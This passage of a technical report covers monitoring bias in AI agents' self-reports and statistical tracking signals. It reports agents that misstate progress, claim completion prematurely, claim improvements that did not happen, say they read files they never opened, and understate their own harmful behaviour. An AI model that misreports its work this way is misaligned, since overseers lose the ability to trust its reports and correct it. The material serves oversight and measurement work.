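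### Reports made during a task

An agent has an obvious reason to call the job done in its final report. On τ²-bench, Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in reports made earlier in a task. They counted a telecom task as complete once the simulated phone and account passed the benchmark's checks. For the 20 tasks that should end in a transfer to a human, they also required the agent to have made the transfer. An earlier version of their rule left out this requirement and treated those 20 tasks as complete from the first message. Agents that correctly said they were still gathering information would have looked like under-reporters, but an audit caught the mistake.

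The table shows the share of correct reports at each stage for four generations of OpenAI models, oldest first, and one Google model. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it shows the share after the JSON wrapper was removed.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
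| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The older models were wrong about the middle of a task nearly every time. Five models did worst at this stage, and 82% to 90% of their wrong tags named a stage they had already left. For example, an agent that had changed a customer's settings would report that it was still preparing to act. The other 10% to 18% declared the task complete too early. With the stages numbered 1 to 3, GPT-4.1's mean error in the middle of a task works out at roughly −0.6 to −0.75, which is heavy under-reporting. But roughly one in ten of its mid-task reports, and perhaps as many as one in six, claimed completion prematurely. The mean does not show these premature claims, which are the more dangerous error where software uses the agent's report to decide when to stop.

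The newer models mostly no longer had the mid-task problem but were slow to report completion. Every wrong tag that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave after completion named an earlier stage. Much of this may be because "completed" is ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion on the transfer tasks (0 of 18 reports). On the other tasks, it never did so before the customer had said something like "it works now" (0 of 42). These two situations account for 60 of its 70 errors at this stage. A human support worker might also wait for the customer's confirmation, and a monitor built on that definition of completion would detect much less bias.

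Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support scenarios, to control when a report was due. The conversation up to each checkpoint is fixed, and the model writes only the next turn. Accuracy again dropped in the middle for most models, but largely because they left out the report or called the next tool instead. These failures neither overstate nor understate progress. Reports of the wrong stage accounted for at most 13.6 percentage points of the results at any checkpoint, and for less than 2 points at all but one. Claude Opus 5, which was right after completion only 63.6% of the time on τ²-bench, scored 98.8% at the equivalent point in StageIF, so its caution was not a fixed trait.

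Over-reporting can be just as sensitive to the setting. In one StageIF experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to being finished. A monitor could correctly detect such a rise, and its owner could still wrongly attribute it to a new version of the model.

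These results make averaging over the stages of a task risky. Suppose an agent sends nine progress messages per task, names a stage it has already passed in 4% of them, and falsely reports completion on 36% of tasks. The progress messages contribute 9 × (−0.04) = −0.36 per task and the final reports contribute +0.36. The total stays near zero even though more than a third of the final reports are false. If the tasks then become shorter and the agent sends only four progress messages, the sum rises to +0.20 per task, and the monitor will eventually signal a new bias even though the agent has not changed. Tracking final reports in a separate series avoids both mistakes.

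### Errors that follow one another

A tracking signal follows one source through time, but most of these results are repeated snapshots. Each run of OverclaimBench starts fresh, Yang and colleagues took one report per session, and the checkpoints in StageIF are independent. Snapshots can show how large the average error is, but not whether errors come in streaks or grow as the work goes on.

The τ²-bench conversations follow an agent through a task, and errors became more common as the task went on. Claude Sonnet 5 named the right stage in 30.5% of its reports in the first fifth of the mid-task period and in 5.1% in the last fifth, even though the right answer was the same throughout. For GPT-5.5, the share fell from 21.7% to 7.3%. Wrong reports also clustered within conversations. In 67% of GPT-4.1's conversations with at least two mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong.

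Problems carry over between sessions too. Tang and colleagues compared successive sessions in the same code repository. Developers objected to something in 51.9% of sessions that followed one with an objection, compared with 33.6% of those that followed one without. These figures cover every kind of complaint, but self-reporting problems also tended to recur when counted separately. Reports from one conversation or one repository are therefore not independent.

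*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied an agent that repeatedly edited the pages of the same web app to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, the agent made a change and stated whether it was an improvement. A simulation of visitors, which the agent had no access to, then counted the sign-ups. Across nine series of six cycles, the agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of the cycles.

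If a claimed improvement counts as 1 and a real one as 1, the mean error (claimed minus real) is +0.56. The first change worked in all nine series because the original pages had obvious faults, so all 30 failures fell among the other 45 cycles. The mean error is therefore zero in the first cycle and +0.67 in later cycles.

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sign-ups | +14 | +48 | +9 | −6 | −1 | −6 |
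| Signed error of the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The agent first removed steps from the sign-up process and rewrote a weak landing page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and similar features that many marketers would recommend, and sign-ups fell to 91. Its claims stayed the same throughout, so they became biased once it had made the easy improvements.

This pilot tested a single agent model. The simulated visitors responded to only four page features, and different rules for their behavior would have given a different failure rate. The agent also made each claim before it could know the result, so its error was closer to an optimistic forecast than to a false account of its own work. Park and Choi describe a similar pattern in a real web service, where an agent ran for six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while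 sign-ups, payments and visitor numbers stayed flat or at zero. That is one uncontrolled case, and the agent's instructions had rewarded new analysis rather than results.

The pilot mainly shows that a monitor can miss a bias if its baseline is set after the bias begins. If the expected bias had been estimated from the first three cycles of the series above, it would have been zero, and the monitor could have detected the later change. If estimation had started at the fourth cycle, the monitor would have treated an error of +1 per report as normal and raised no alarm.

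## The direction and size of errors in stated confidence and capability

AI agents nearly always overstate their probability of success on coding and command-line tasks, by 13 to 77 percentage points in most published measurements. Errors in other kinds of self-assessment are less predictable, and can change direction when the questions get easier, when someone asks partway through the task, or when the question is about the agent's own misconduct.

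### Before, during and after a coding task

The fullest figures come from Kaddour and colleagues, who used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a second agent on the same model estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished patches, this assessor gave GPT-5.2-Codex an average chance of 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed the tests. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the mean signed error at each stage, in percentage points. In the last row, the assessor was prompted to search for bugs before giving a number.

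| When the assessor gave the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| 25% of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| 50% of the way through | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| 75% of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the work | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the work, searching for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

At the error rates discussed earlier, faulty tests would account for about four points of GPT-5.2-Codex's gap, so they cannot explain errors of this size. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

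Claude's error fell from +31 to −10 during the work, then rose to +34 once there was a finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues call the mid-task decline "cold feet", and it was of almost no use for predicting whether a task would succeed. Average confidence on tasks that succeeded stayed within five points of average confidence on tasks that failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly further on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on the others (38 points). A monitor that averaged Claude's three mid-task estimates would find a bias of about +10, less than a third of the bias at the start or end of the task.

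Another experiment found confidence moving the opposite way. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to estimate their probability of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

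The two studies used different Claude models and asked about confidence in different ways. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues showed a partial record to a separate assessor, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Either difference could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Until someone tests the two differences separately, a mid-task baseline applies only to the model and exact question that produced it.

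### Experience of failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested simpler tasks, the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench. The models estimated their chance of success before each attempt, with hidden reasoning switched off so that they could not solve the problem first. Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than their predecessors, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Greater general ability is therefore a weak reason to expect a smaller bias.

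In a further experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for solving a problem and costing $1 for failing. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, and they told it the result of each contract it accepted. At the end of the series, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, but some had changed their decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, although its stated probabilities had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 barely changed its probabilities or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

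A monitor of stated confidence would have missed most of Sonnet's improvement. Its baseline would also have to account for whether an agent sees its past results, because a baseline estimated without that feedback may be too high for an agent that gets it.

### Correcting a known bias

If an agent is always about 38 points too confident, its owner can correct the number without changing the agent. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes:

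corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* + *d* × stated probability)))

Fitting the two constants, *c* and *d*, to the data reduced the expected calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary after-the-fact estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-searching prompt reduced the error only to 0.30 and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

The bug search lowered GPT's estimates by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). It did not make GPT better at telling them apart, and a formula can lower the estimates just as well without a search. For the other two models, the search seemed to add some information. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, although neither difference was statistically significant with so few successes.

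The 0.01 needs some caution because a curve of this kind makes the average corrected probability match the success rate on the tasks used to fit it, almost by construction. The curve's value therefore depends on how well it holds for later tasks. It also leaves the ranking of the tasks unchanged. GPT's after-the-fact estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, not far above guessing, so the corrected estimates would mostly sit close to 35% regardless of the patch's quality. Such estimates are good enough for planning a month of work but don't help much in deciding which patches to check.

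*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more favorable about ranking, concluding that confidence scores are useful for ordering tasks but need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities. Stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods it used to ask for confidence. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. That might explain high confidence after the work, but it hardly explains the average confidence of 99% that Gemini 3 Pro stated before starting.

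### Easy and hard questions

SWE-bench Pro is a hard benchmark, and difficulty by itself tends to produce overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were underconfident on the easier sets, such as science trivia.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping the subject fixed. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables, so chance doesn't affect the errors. For the one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%, an error of +24.6 points. For the 20-year margin, the stated average was 80.5% and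 the true figure was 92.0%, an error of −11.5 points.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than the success rate does. A straight line through the two LifeEval results gives zero error at a true success rate of about 66%, with overconfidence below that rate and underconfidence above it. The same models could therefore appear overconfident or underconfident depending on the difficulty of their tasks.

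The effect was much weaker in the five models that reason before answering. When the best achievable success rate fell by ten points, their overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the other six. More recent agents also seem to show a weak effect. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. Success rates fell by 10 to 24 points from an easier benchmark to a harder one, while overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3.

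Some underconfidence comes from how a question is designed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the mean signed error of their stated probabilities. A quarter of the questions asked for facts unknowable to anyone who wasn't there, such as the color of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day. On these, the stronger models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, but they were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

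### Results for recent models

Models from the second half of 2026 are still overconfident on most tests, but by widely varying amounts. The table combines the three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested with two from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez gave models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence score with every answer. In the "clean" condition, the model's folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the "buried" condition it held the whole collection. The errors for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are averages calculated from Sánchez's published confidence groups.

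| Model | Task | Success rate | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Command line, easier set | 73% | +13 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line, harder set | 62% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | Command line, easier set | 55% | +22 |
| Tmax-9B | Command line, harder set | 32% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, easier set | 42% | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, harder set | 22% | +41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, clean | 89% | +2 |
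| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, buried | 81% | +8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, clean | 83% | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, buried | 79% | +19 |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. The training raised its success rate and cut its overconfidence by 16 or 17 points. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

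The document figures probably overstate the bias. Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but this did not fully correct the problem. Still, the same grader scored both models, and the difference between them is large. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers in the clean condition, so its confidence could not separate the 17% that the grader marked wrong from the rest.

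Fable 5 was well calibrated here, but in its completion reports it often claimed to have read files it had never opened. Confidence in an answer and claims about finished work therefore need separate baselines, even for the same model.

Approval of finished work can also err in either direction. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested recent models as reviewers of correct and incorrect work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong work and rejected 58.4% of the correct work. If half of the work were correct, Opus 5.5 would approve about 85% of all work, an error of +35 points, and Astra would approve about 41%, an error of −9 points. Astra's strictness was of little use because it approved correct and wrong work at almost the same rate. These verdicts are self-reports only when a model reviews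 its own work, but they show that a newer model can go from approving too much to rejecting too much without getting better at telling correct work from wrong.

Attempting a question first does not reliably improve calibration either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they attempted a question. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence generally fell after the attempt, as it should. But on logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was noticeably less well calibrated after it had worked through the problem than before.

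### A score that needs no outcome

Measuring the errors described so far requires knowing the outcomes. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) looks for bias without that knowledge by asking separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure in each situation. Since one of the two must happen, the answers should add up to 100%.

Suppose the true chance of success is *p* percent, and the model answers *s* to the question about success and *f* to the one about failure. Its two signed errors are *s* − *p* and *f* − (100 − *p*). Adding them removes *p*:

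skew = (*s* − *p*) + (*f* − 100 + *p*) = *s* + *f* − 100

Cho and Koshiyama write the same quantity as *s* − (100 − *f*), where *s* is the model's stated percentage chance of success, *f* is its stated chance of failure, and 100 − *f* is the chance of success that *f* implies. If a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of failure, the skew is +15.

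They ran 60 such pairs, covering subjects such as exams, projects and health, on 16 models from eight providers. They called a model optimistic if its average score was positive and pessimistic if it was negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When the scenario stated the true probability, the skew was zero, so the models could give consistent answers.

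Skew measures inconsistency between a model's answers, not their error against the world, so it cannot fully support the labels. A model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure has a skew of zero, even if the true chance of success is 50% and both answers are 30 points too optimistic. The formula also treats success and failure identically. A model that gave the startup a 45% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would score the same +15 as before, even though it rates failure as more likely than success. A positive skew does show that the model gives too much probability, in total, to whichever outcome the question names.

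Cho and Koshiyama's own breakdown supports this reading. GPT-5.4-mini had a skew of +13.1, but its average answers were about 7 points above 50 for success and 6 above 50 for failure. They describe this as joint inflation, not directional optimism. There is a stronger case for calling Sonnet 4.6 pessimistic, since most of its −7.7 skew came from low answers about success, but without known outcomes we can't tell whether those answers were too low.

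A monitor can still use skew to check how a question's wording affects an agent's answers. If the agent states both its chance of success, *s*, and its chance of failure, *f*, for each task, the monitor can average the two implied chances of success, (*s* + 100 − *f*) / 2, which is 62.5% for the startup. Averaging cancels out a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question names, but preserves any bias toward success. The monitor can compare this average with outcomes as usual and track skew as a second series, which it can calculate before the outcomes are known.

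Each model's score was fairly stable. Its sign stayed the same when the prompt and sampling settings changed in the models that Cho and Koshiyama rechecked, and scores varied far more between models than between languages. An explicit warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points.

However, later training could change the skew completely. They compared versions of the same model before and after its training as a chatbot, and found that all five Qwen models moved in the negative direction and all four Llama models in the positive one, by up to 41 points. The skew also depended on the type of question. In a small pilot with seven models, ratings of how significant the opportunities and risks were skewed positive in all seven (+16 to +42), while ratings of how strongly to recommend acting or not acting skewed negative in six (−13 to −69).

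### Predictions about the model's own behavior

A capability report describes what an agent can do, but a developer may also want to know what the agent would do, such as whether it would lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often 12 model configurations behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict those rates. When given only a description of the situation, the models underestimated the rates by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, which tests agents for safety risks.

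To find out how much of this came from talking about themselves, Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions for themselves were 0.15 lower than for a generic agent (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.19). Showing them the exact test questions reduced the difference to 0.09. On a test of ability, where a high score reflects well on the model, naming the model raised its prediction. The shift is therefore in the flattering direction, not always downward. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the parts of the study they planned in advance.

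Overstated ability and understated misconduct both make the agent look better, but their errors have opposite signs and would cancel out in a single running total. A monitor for self-flattering errors should reverse the sign of errors about harmful behavior before adding them to the rest, or keep them in a separate series.

The self-reports were also a poor guide to which situations were risky. Their correlation with the measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.16 for predictions about a generic agent and 0.53 for the average behavior of other models. In the sycophancy test, which measured how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it never would. If a model always predicts a rate of zero, its signed error is the measured rate with a minus sign, so the tracking signal will move if the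 model starts giving in more often, even though its reports have not changed.

One possible remedy is to train a model on a record of its own behavior, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four models. The models became better at predicting the behavior covered by the training data, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Correcting the reports without retraining the model, as Platt scaling does, avoids this problem.

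### Biases that can serve as a baseline

Overconfidence about whole coding and command-line tasks is the most consistent of these biases. Kaddour, Barkan, Suvarna and their colleagues found it in every model they tested when the estimate came before or after the work. A monitor can expect a new agent to be overconfident on these tasks, but has to measure by how much for each agent and kind of task.

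If a monitor subtracts an agent's expected error and watches for changes, an alarm means that the agent's error has moved from its usual level. Suppose an agent is normally 38 points overconfident, then moves to easier work where it states 80% and succeeds 60% of the time. Its raw error is now +20 and its adjusted error is −18, so the monitor would report a shift toward underconfidence in an agent that is still badly overconfident. The monitor should therefore show the raw error next to the adjusted one and compare tasks of similar difficulty. At the rates Michael and colleagues found, moving from tasks with a 60% success rate to tasks with a 30% rate would alone add about five points of overconfidence for reasoning models and about 22 for their other models.

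Mid-task confidence would make a poor shared baseline because it rose in one study, fell in another and changed sign within Claude Opus 4.5's runs. Measuring skew requires keeping the model and wording fixed, and setting a new baseline after any further training. Self-descriptions shifted consistently in the flattering direction once the sign was adjusted for what counts as flattering, but the size of the shift is an average over many models and behaviors. The shift is a reason to ask about a generic agent as well, but the average is too rough to subtract from any one model's answer.

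## Choosing a statistic: running sums, smoothed errors and one-sided charts

Stock control mainly used two statistics, the running-sum signal and the smoothed-error signal. Both need different alarm limits from the usual ones when an AI agent makes the forecasts. The CUSUM chart, which comes from factory quality control, suits agents better because it keeps returning to zero while there is no bias. All three are calculated from the same series of signed errors.

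### How to calculate each statistic

In the ten-task example, the running-sum signal used a plain average for the MAD. Stock control programs usually updated the MAD with each new error instead, as in the version that Gardner simulated in 1985:

total = previous total + *e*

MAD = *a* × |*e*| + (1 − *a*) × previous MAD

running-sum signal = total / MAD

Here *e* is the newest signed error, |*e*| is its absolute value, and *a* is a smoothing constant between 0 and 1. A small *a* gives the newest error little weight.

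Trigg's smoothed-error signal keeps the same MAD but replaces the total with a weighted average of the errors:

smoothed error = *a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × previous smoothed error

smoothed-error signal = smoothed error / MAD

The smoothed error signal lies between −1 and +1. Baylor University's *Chapter 10*, a set of forecasting notes, treats errors as nonrandom when the signal exceeds 0.5 with a smoothing constant of 0.1, or 0.74 with a constant of 0.2. If every error has the same sign, the signal approaches 1 even if errors are rare, so, like the running sum, it is unsuitable for records that can reveal only overclaims.

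The British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM chart in 1954. It uses errors divided by their standard deviation, *z*, and keeps one sum for each direction:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + *z* − *k*)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − *z* − *k*)

Both sums start at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when either reaches a threshold, *h*. The upper sum detects over-reporting and the lower sum under-reporting. The allowance, *k*, is the amount of error per report that the chart tolerates. With an allowance of 0.5, an error of +2 standard deviations adds 1.5 to the upper sum, and an error of zero subtracts 0.5. When the reports are unbiased, the allowance repeatedly brings both sums back to zero.

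The usual allowance is half the bias that the chart is mainly meant to detect. According to Bourazas's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this choice gives the shortest average delay for a shift of that size among all charts with the same false alarm rate. The threshold then sets the false alarm rate. The table gives average run lengths published by the software company SAS for charts that detect bias in either direction. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors and a bias that is present from the start.

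| Bias, in standard deviations | *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4 | *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | *k* = 0.25, *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 168 | 465 | 1,036 |
| 0.25 | 74.2 | 139.5 | 124.6 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The middle column shows a common standard setting. Running only the upper sum doubles the gap between false alarms to 931 reports and hardly changes the detection delays for biases of half a standard deviation or more. With the smaller allowance in the right-hand column, the monitor raises less than half as many false alarms as with the standard setting and detects small biases slightly sooner, but it takes about four reports longer to detect a bias of one standard deviation.

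### Running sum or smoothed error

Older forecasting papers often use "CUSUM" for the running-sum signal, which has no allowance and never restarts by itself. The title of Gardner's 1985 paper, which compared the running sum with the smoothed error, uses the word in this sense. In each of the 1,000 simulated series, demand jumped to a new level in period 21, and both signals had limits that gave one false alarm per 100 periods on average. The table gives the average number of periods before an alarm when both the forecast and the signal had a smoothing constant of 0.1.

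| Jump, in standard deviations | Running sum | Smoothed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The running sum detected the smallest jump three times as fast as the smoothed error did, and the largest about a period more slowly. Gardner was testing McKenzie's 1978 suggestion that the signal should have a smaller smoothing constant than the forecast, which makes the signal less noisy, so a real change stands out more. Reducing the signal's constant to 0.05 cut the smoothed error's delay for the smallest jump from 56.9 periods to 38.9, but the running sum took only 17.8.

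The smoothed error performed much worse when the forecast adapted faster. With a smoothing constant of 0.3 for the forecast and 0.1 for the signal, the smoothed error took 40.6 periods to detect a jump of one standard deviation, compared with 8.1 for the running sum. Gardner recommended the running sum for expensive or fast-selling items, where even small changes in demand require action. For cheap, slow-selling items, Gardner preferred the smoothed error because investigating small changes may cost more than it saves.

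Three years later, in *Dominant tracking signals*, McClain came to the opposite conclusion. McClain argued that earlier researchers had measured performance inadequately, and that this was also why the published limits did not produce the false alarm rates claimed for them. By McClain's own criteria, the smoothed error was substantially better than the running sum, and better smoothing constants improved both.

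Later comparisons did not settle which statistic is best. *The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* (1995) judged methods by their probability of detecting a jump early, and a chart that tests each error separately did best. Krishnamurthy (2006), in *A comparison of the relative efficiency of tracking signals in forecast control*, simulated five signals and found that the best one could change with the smoothing constant and the target false alarm rate. Part of the difficulty is making the comparison fair. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) points out, about a related pair of charts, that a method that gives more weight to past data will detect small shifts sooner, so the other method should have a smaller smoothing constant before the two are compared.

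The dispute concerns only exponentially smoothed forecasts. For most other forecasting methods, *Automatic monitoring of forecast errors* (Gardner, 1983) recommended a signal based on autocorrelation, the tendency of successive errors to resemble each other. This signal could help find streaks in an agent's reports, but it is a poor test for directional misreporting because it can't distinguish a run of overestimates from a run of underestimates.

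### Why the old limits fail for agents

Exponential smoothing corrects itself after every miss. With the signed error defined as forecast minus actual, each new forecast is

next forecast = forecast − *α* × *e*

where *α* is the forecast's smoothing constant. Each error therefore equals the drop in the forecast divided by *α*. When these drops are added up over many periods, all the forecasts in between cancel:

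sum of errors = (first forecast − latest forecast) / *α*

In IBM's example, the forecast rose from 19 to 19.2 after sales of 21. The formula gives (19 − 19.2) / 0.1 = −2, which is the only error so far. After a thousand periods, the sum would still depend only on the first and latest forecasts, so it cannot grow large as long as the forecast stays close to demand.

If demand is steady and its noise is normal with standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of the sum levels off at

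*σ* / √(*α*(2 − *α*))

With *α* = 0.1 this is 2.3*σ*, or about 2.8 times the MAD. It also explains most of the variation in Gardner's limits, which fell from about 6.3 to 4.0 as the forecast's constant rose from 0.1 to 0.3. A larger constant makes the sum less variable, and in every setting the limit is between 2.2 and 2.5 times the sum's standard deviation.

An agent's errors have no such brake. An agent that states an 80% chance of success usually doesn't learn the result before its next estimate, and even when Barkan and colleagues told models their results, some barely adjusted. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the standard deviation of their sum is *σ*√*n* after *n* reports. The MAD of normal errors is about 0.80*σ*, so the running-sum signal has a standard deviation of

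*σ*√*n* / 0.80*σ* ≈ 1.25√*n*

which passes 2.8 at about the fifth report and continues to grow. (An honest agent that always states 80% has the same ratio, since its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a MAD of 0.32.) The table shows how often an unbiased agent would be outside the customary limit of 4, assuming that the monitor knows the true MAD.

| Reports so far | Chance that the signal is beyond 4 | Limit needed for a 5% chance |
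|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 7.8 |
| 25 | 52% | 12.3 |
| 50 | 65% | 17.4 |
| 100 | 75% | 24.6 |

These are the chances of a false alarm at a single check, so a monitor that checks after every report has a higher overall risk. IBM's advice to wait for a second breach would help little, because a sum that has passed the limit will often still be past it at the next report.

A limit that widens with √*n* controls the false alarm rate at each check but creates another problem, already known from surgical monitoring. Hospitals often monitor operations with a variable life-adjusted display, a running total of expected minus observed deaths, which is calculated in the same way as a running total of stated probabilities minus outcomes. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, object that a surgeon with a run of good results can "build up credit" and be far from the limit when performance worsens.

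Steiner and Woodall compared the running total with a CUSUM chart in simulations where the expected death rate was 10%. When six patients in a row died shortly before the hundredth operation, the CUSUM was past its limit at that operation in 100% of the simulations and the running total in 32%. The running total did better in one situation, early in simulations where the true death rate was 2% from the start rather than the expected 1%. At patient 25, it was past its limit in 8% of these simulations, compared with 1% for the CUSUM, but by patient 200 the CUSUM was ahead by 32% to 21%. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the running total, which is easy to read, while a CUSUM in the background is used to trigger alarms.

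An agent's early underconfidence can offset later overconfidence in the same way. Suppose an agent states 80% on every task and succeeds on 90% of the first hundred. Its errors sum to −10. If an update then reduces its success rate to 60%, each task adds 0.2 on average, and the sum takes about 50 tasks to return to zero. The upper sum of a CUSUM would be near zero when the update arrived, so the earlier underconfidence would not delay the alarm.

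### Bias that does not correct itself

Gardner objected to the smoothed error mainly because it often resets before it can raise an alarm. When demand jumps, an exponentially smoothed forecast closes a fixed fraction of the gap each period, so the errors shrink and their smoothed average shrinks with them. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, prove that the expected error returns to zero after such a jump, and that it returns faster when the smoothing constant is larger.

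With the settings in the table of jumps, where both constants are 0.1, the smoothed error peaks about ten periods after the jump at 39% of the jump's size, ignoring noise, and then declines. For a jump of half a standard deviation, the signal peaks at about 0.24, well below Gardner's limit of 0.466. An alarm therefore needs a large contribution from noise, which is why it took 56.9 periods on average. The running sum settles permanently about 6.1 MADs from its starting point, close to its limit of 6.3, so a little noise is enough to push it over.

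When an agent overstates its chances by the same amount on every task, its average error doesn't shrink. If that error is half a standard deviation, the smoothed-error signal rises to about 0.56 and stays there. Gardner's objection therefore doesn't apply to persistent bias in an agent, and the running sum loses much of its advantage.

The limit still has to change because the errors of a self-correcting forecast partly cancel, which makes their weighted average less noisy than that of independent errors. In Gardner's simulation, the limit of 0.466 was about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, so the signal of an unbiased forecast would exceed it at roughly 2.5% of checks. For an unbiased agent with independent normal errors, the same limit is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and the signal would exceed it at about 10% of checks. Raising the limit to 0.64 brings the rate back to roughly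 2.5%. The signal of an agent with a bias of half a standard deviation would then exceed the limit more than a third of the time, so it would soon trigger an alarm.

### Charts for stated probabilities

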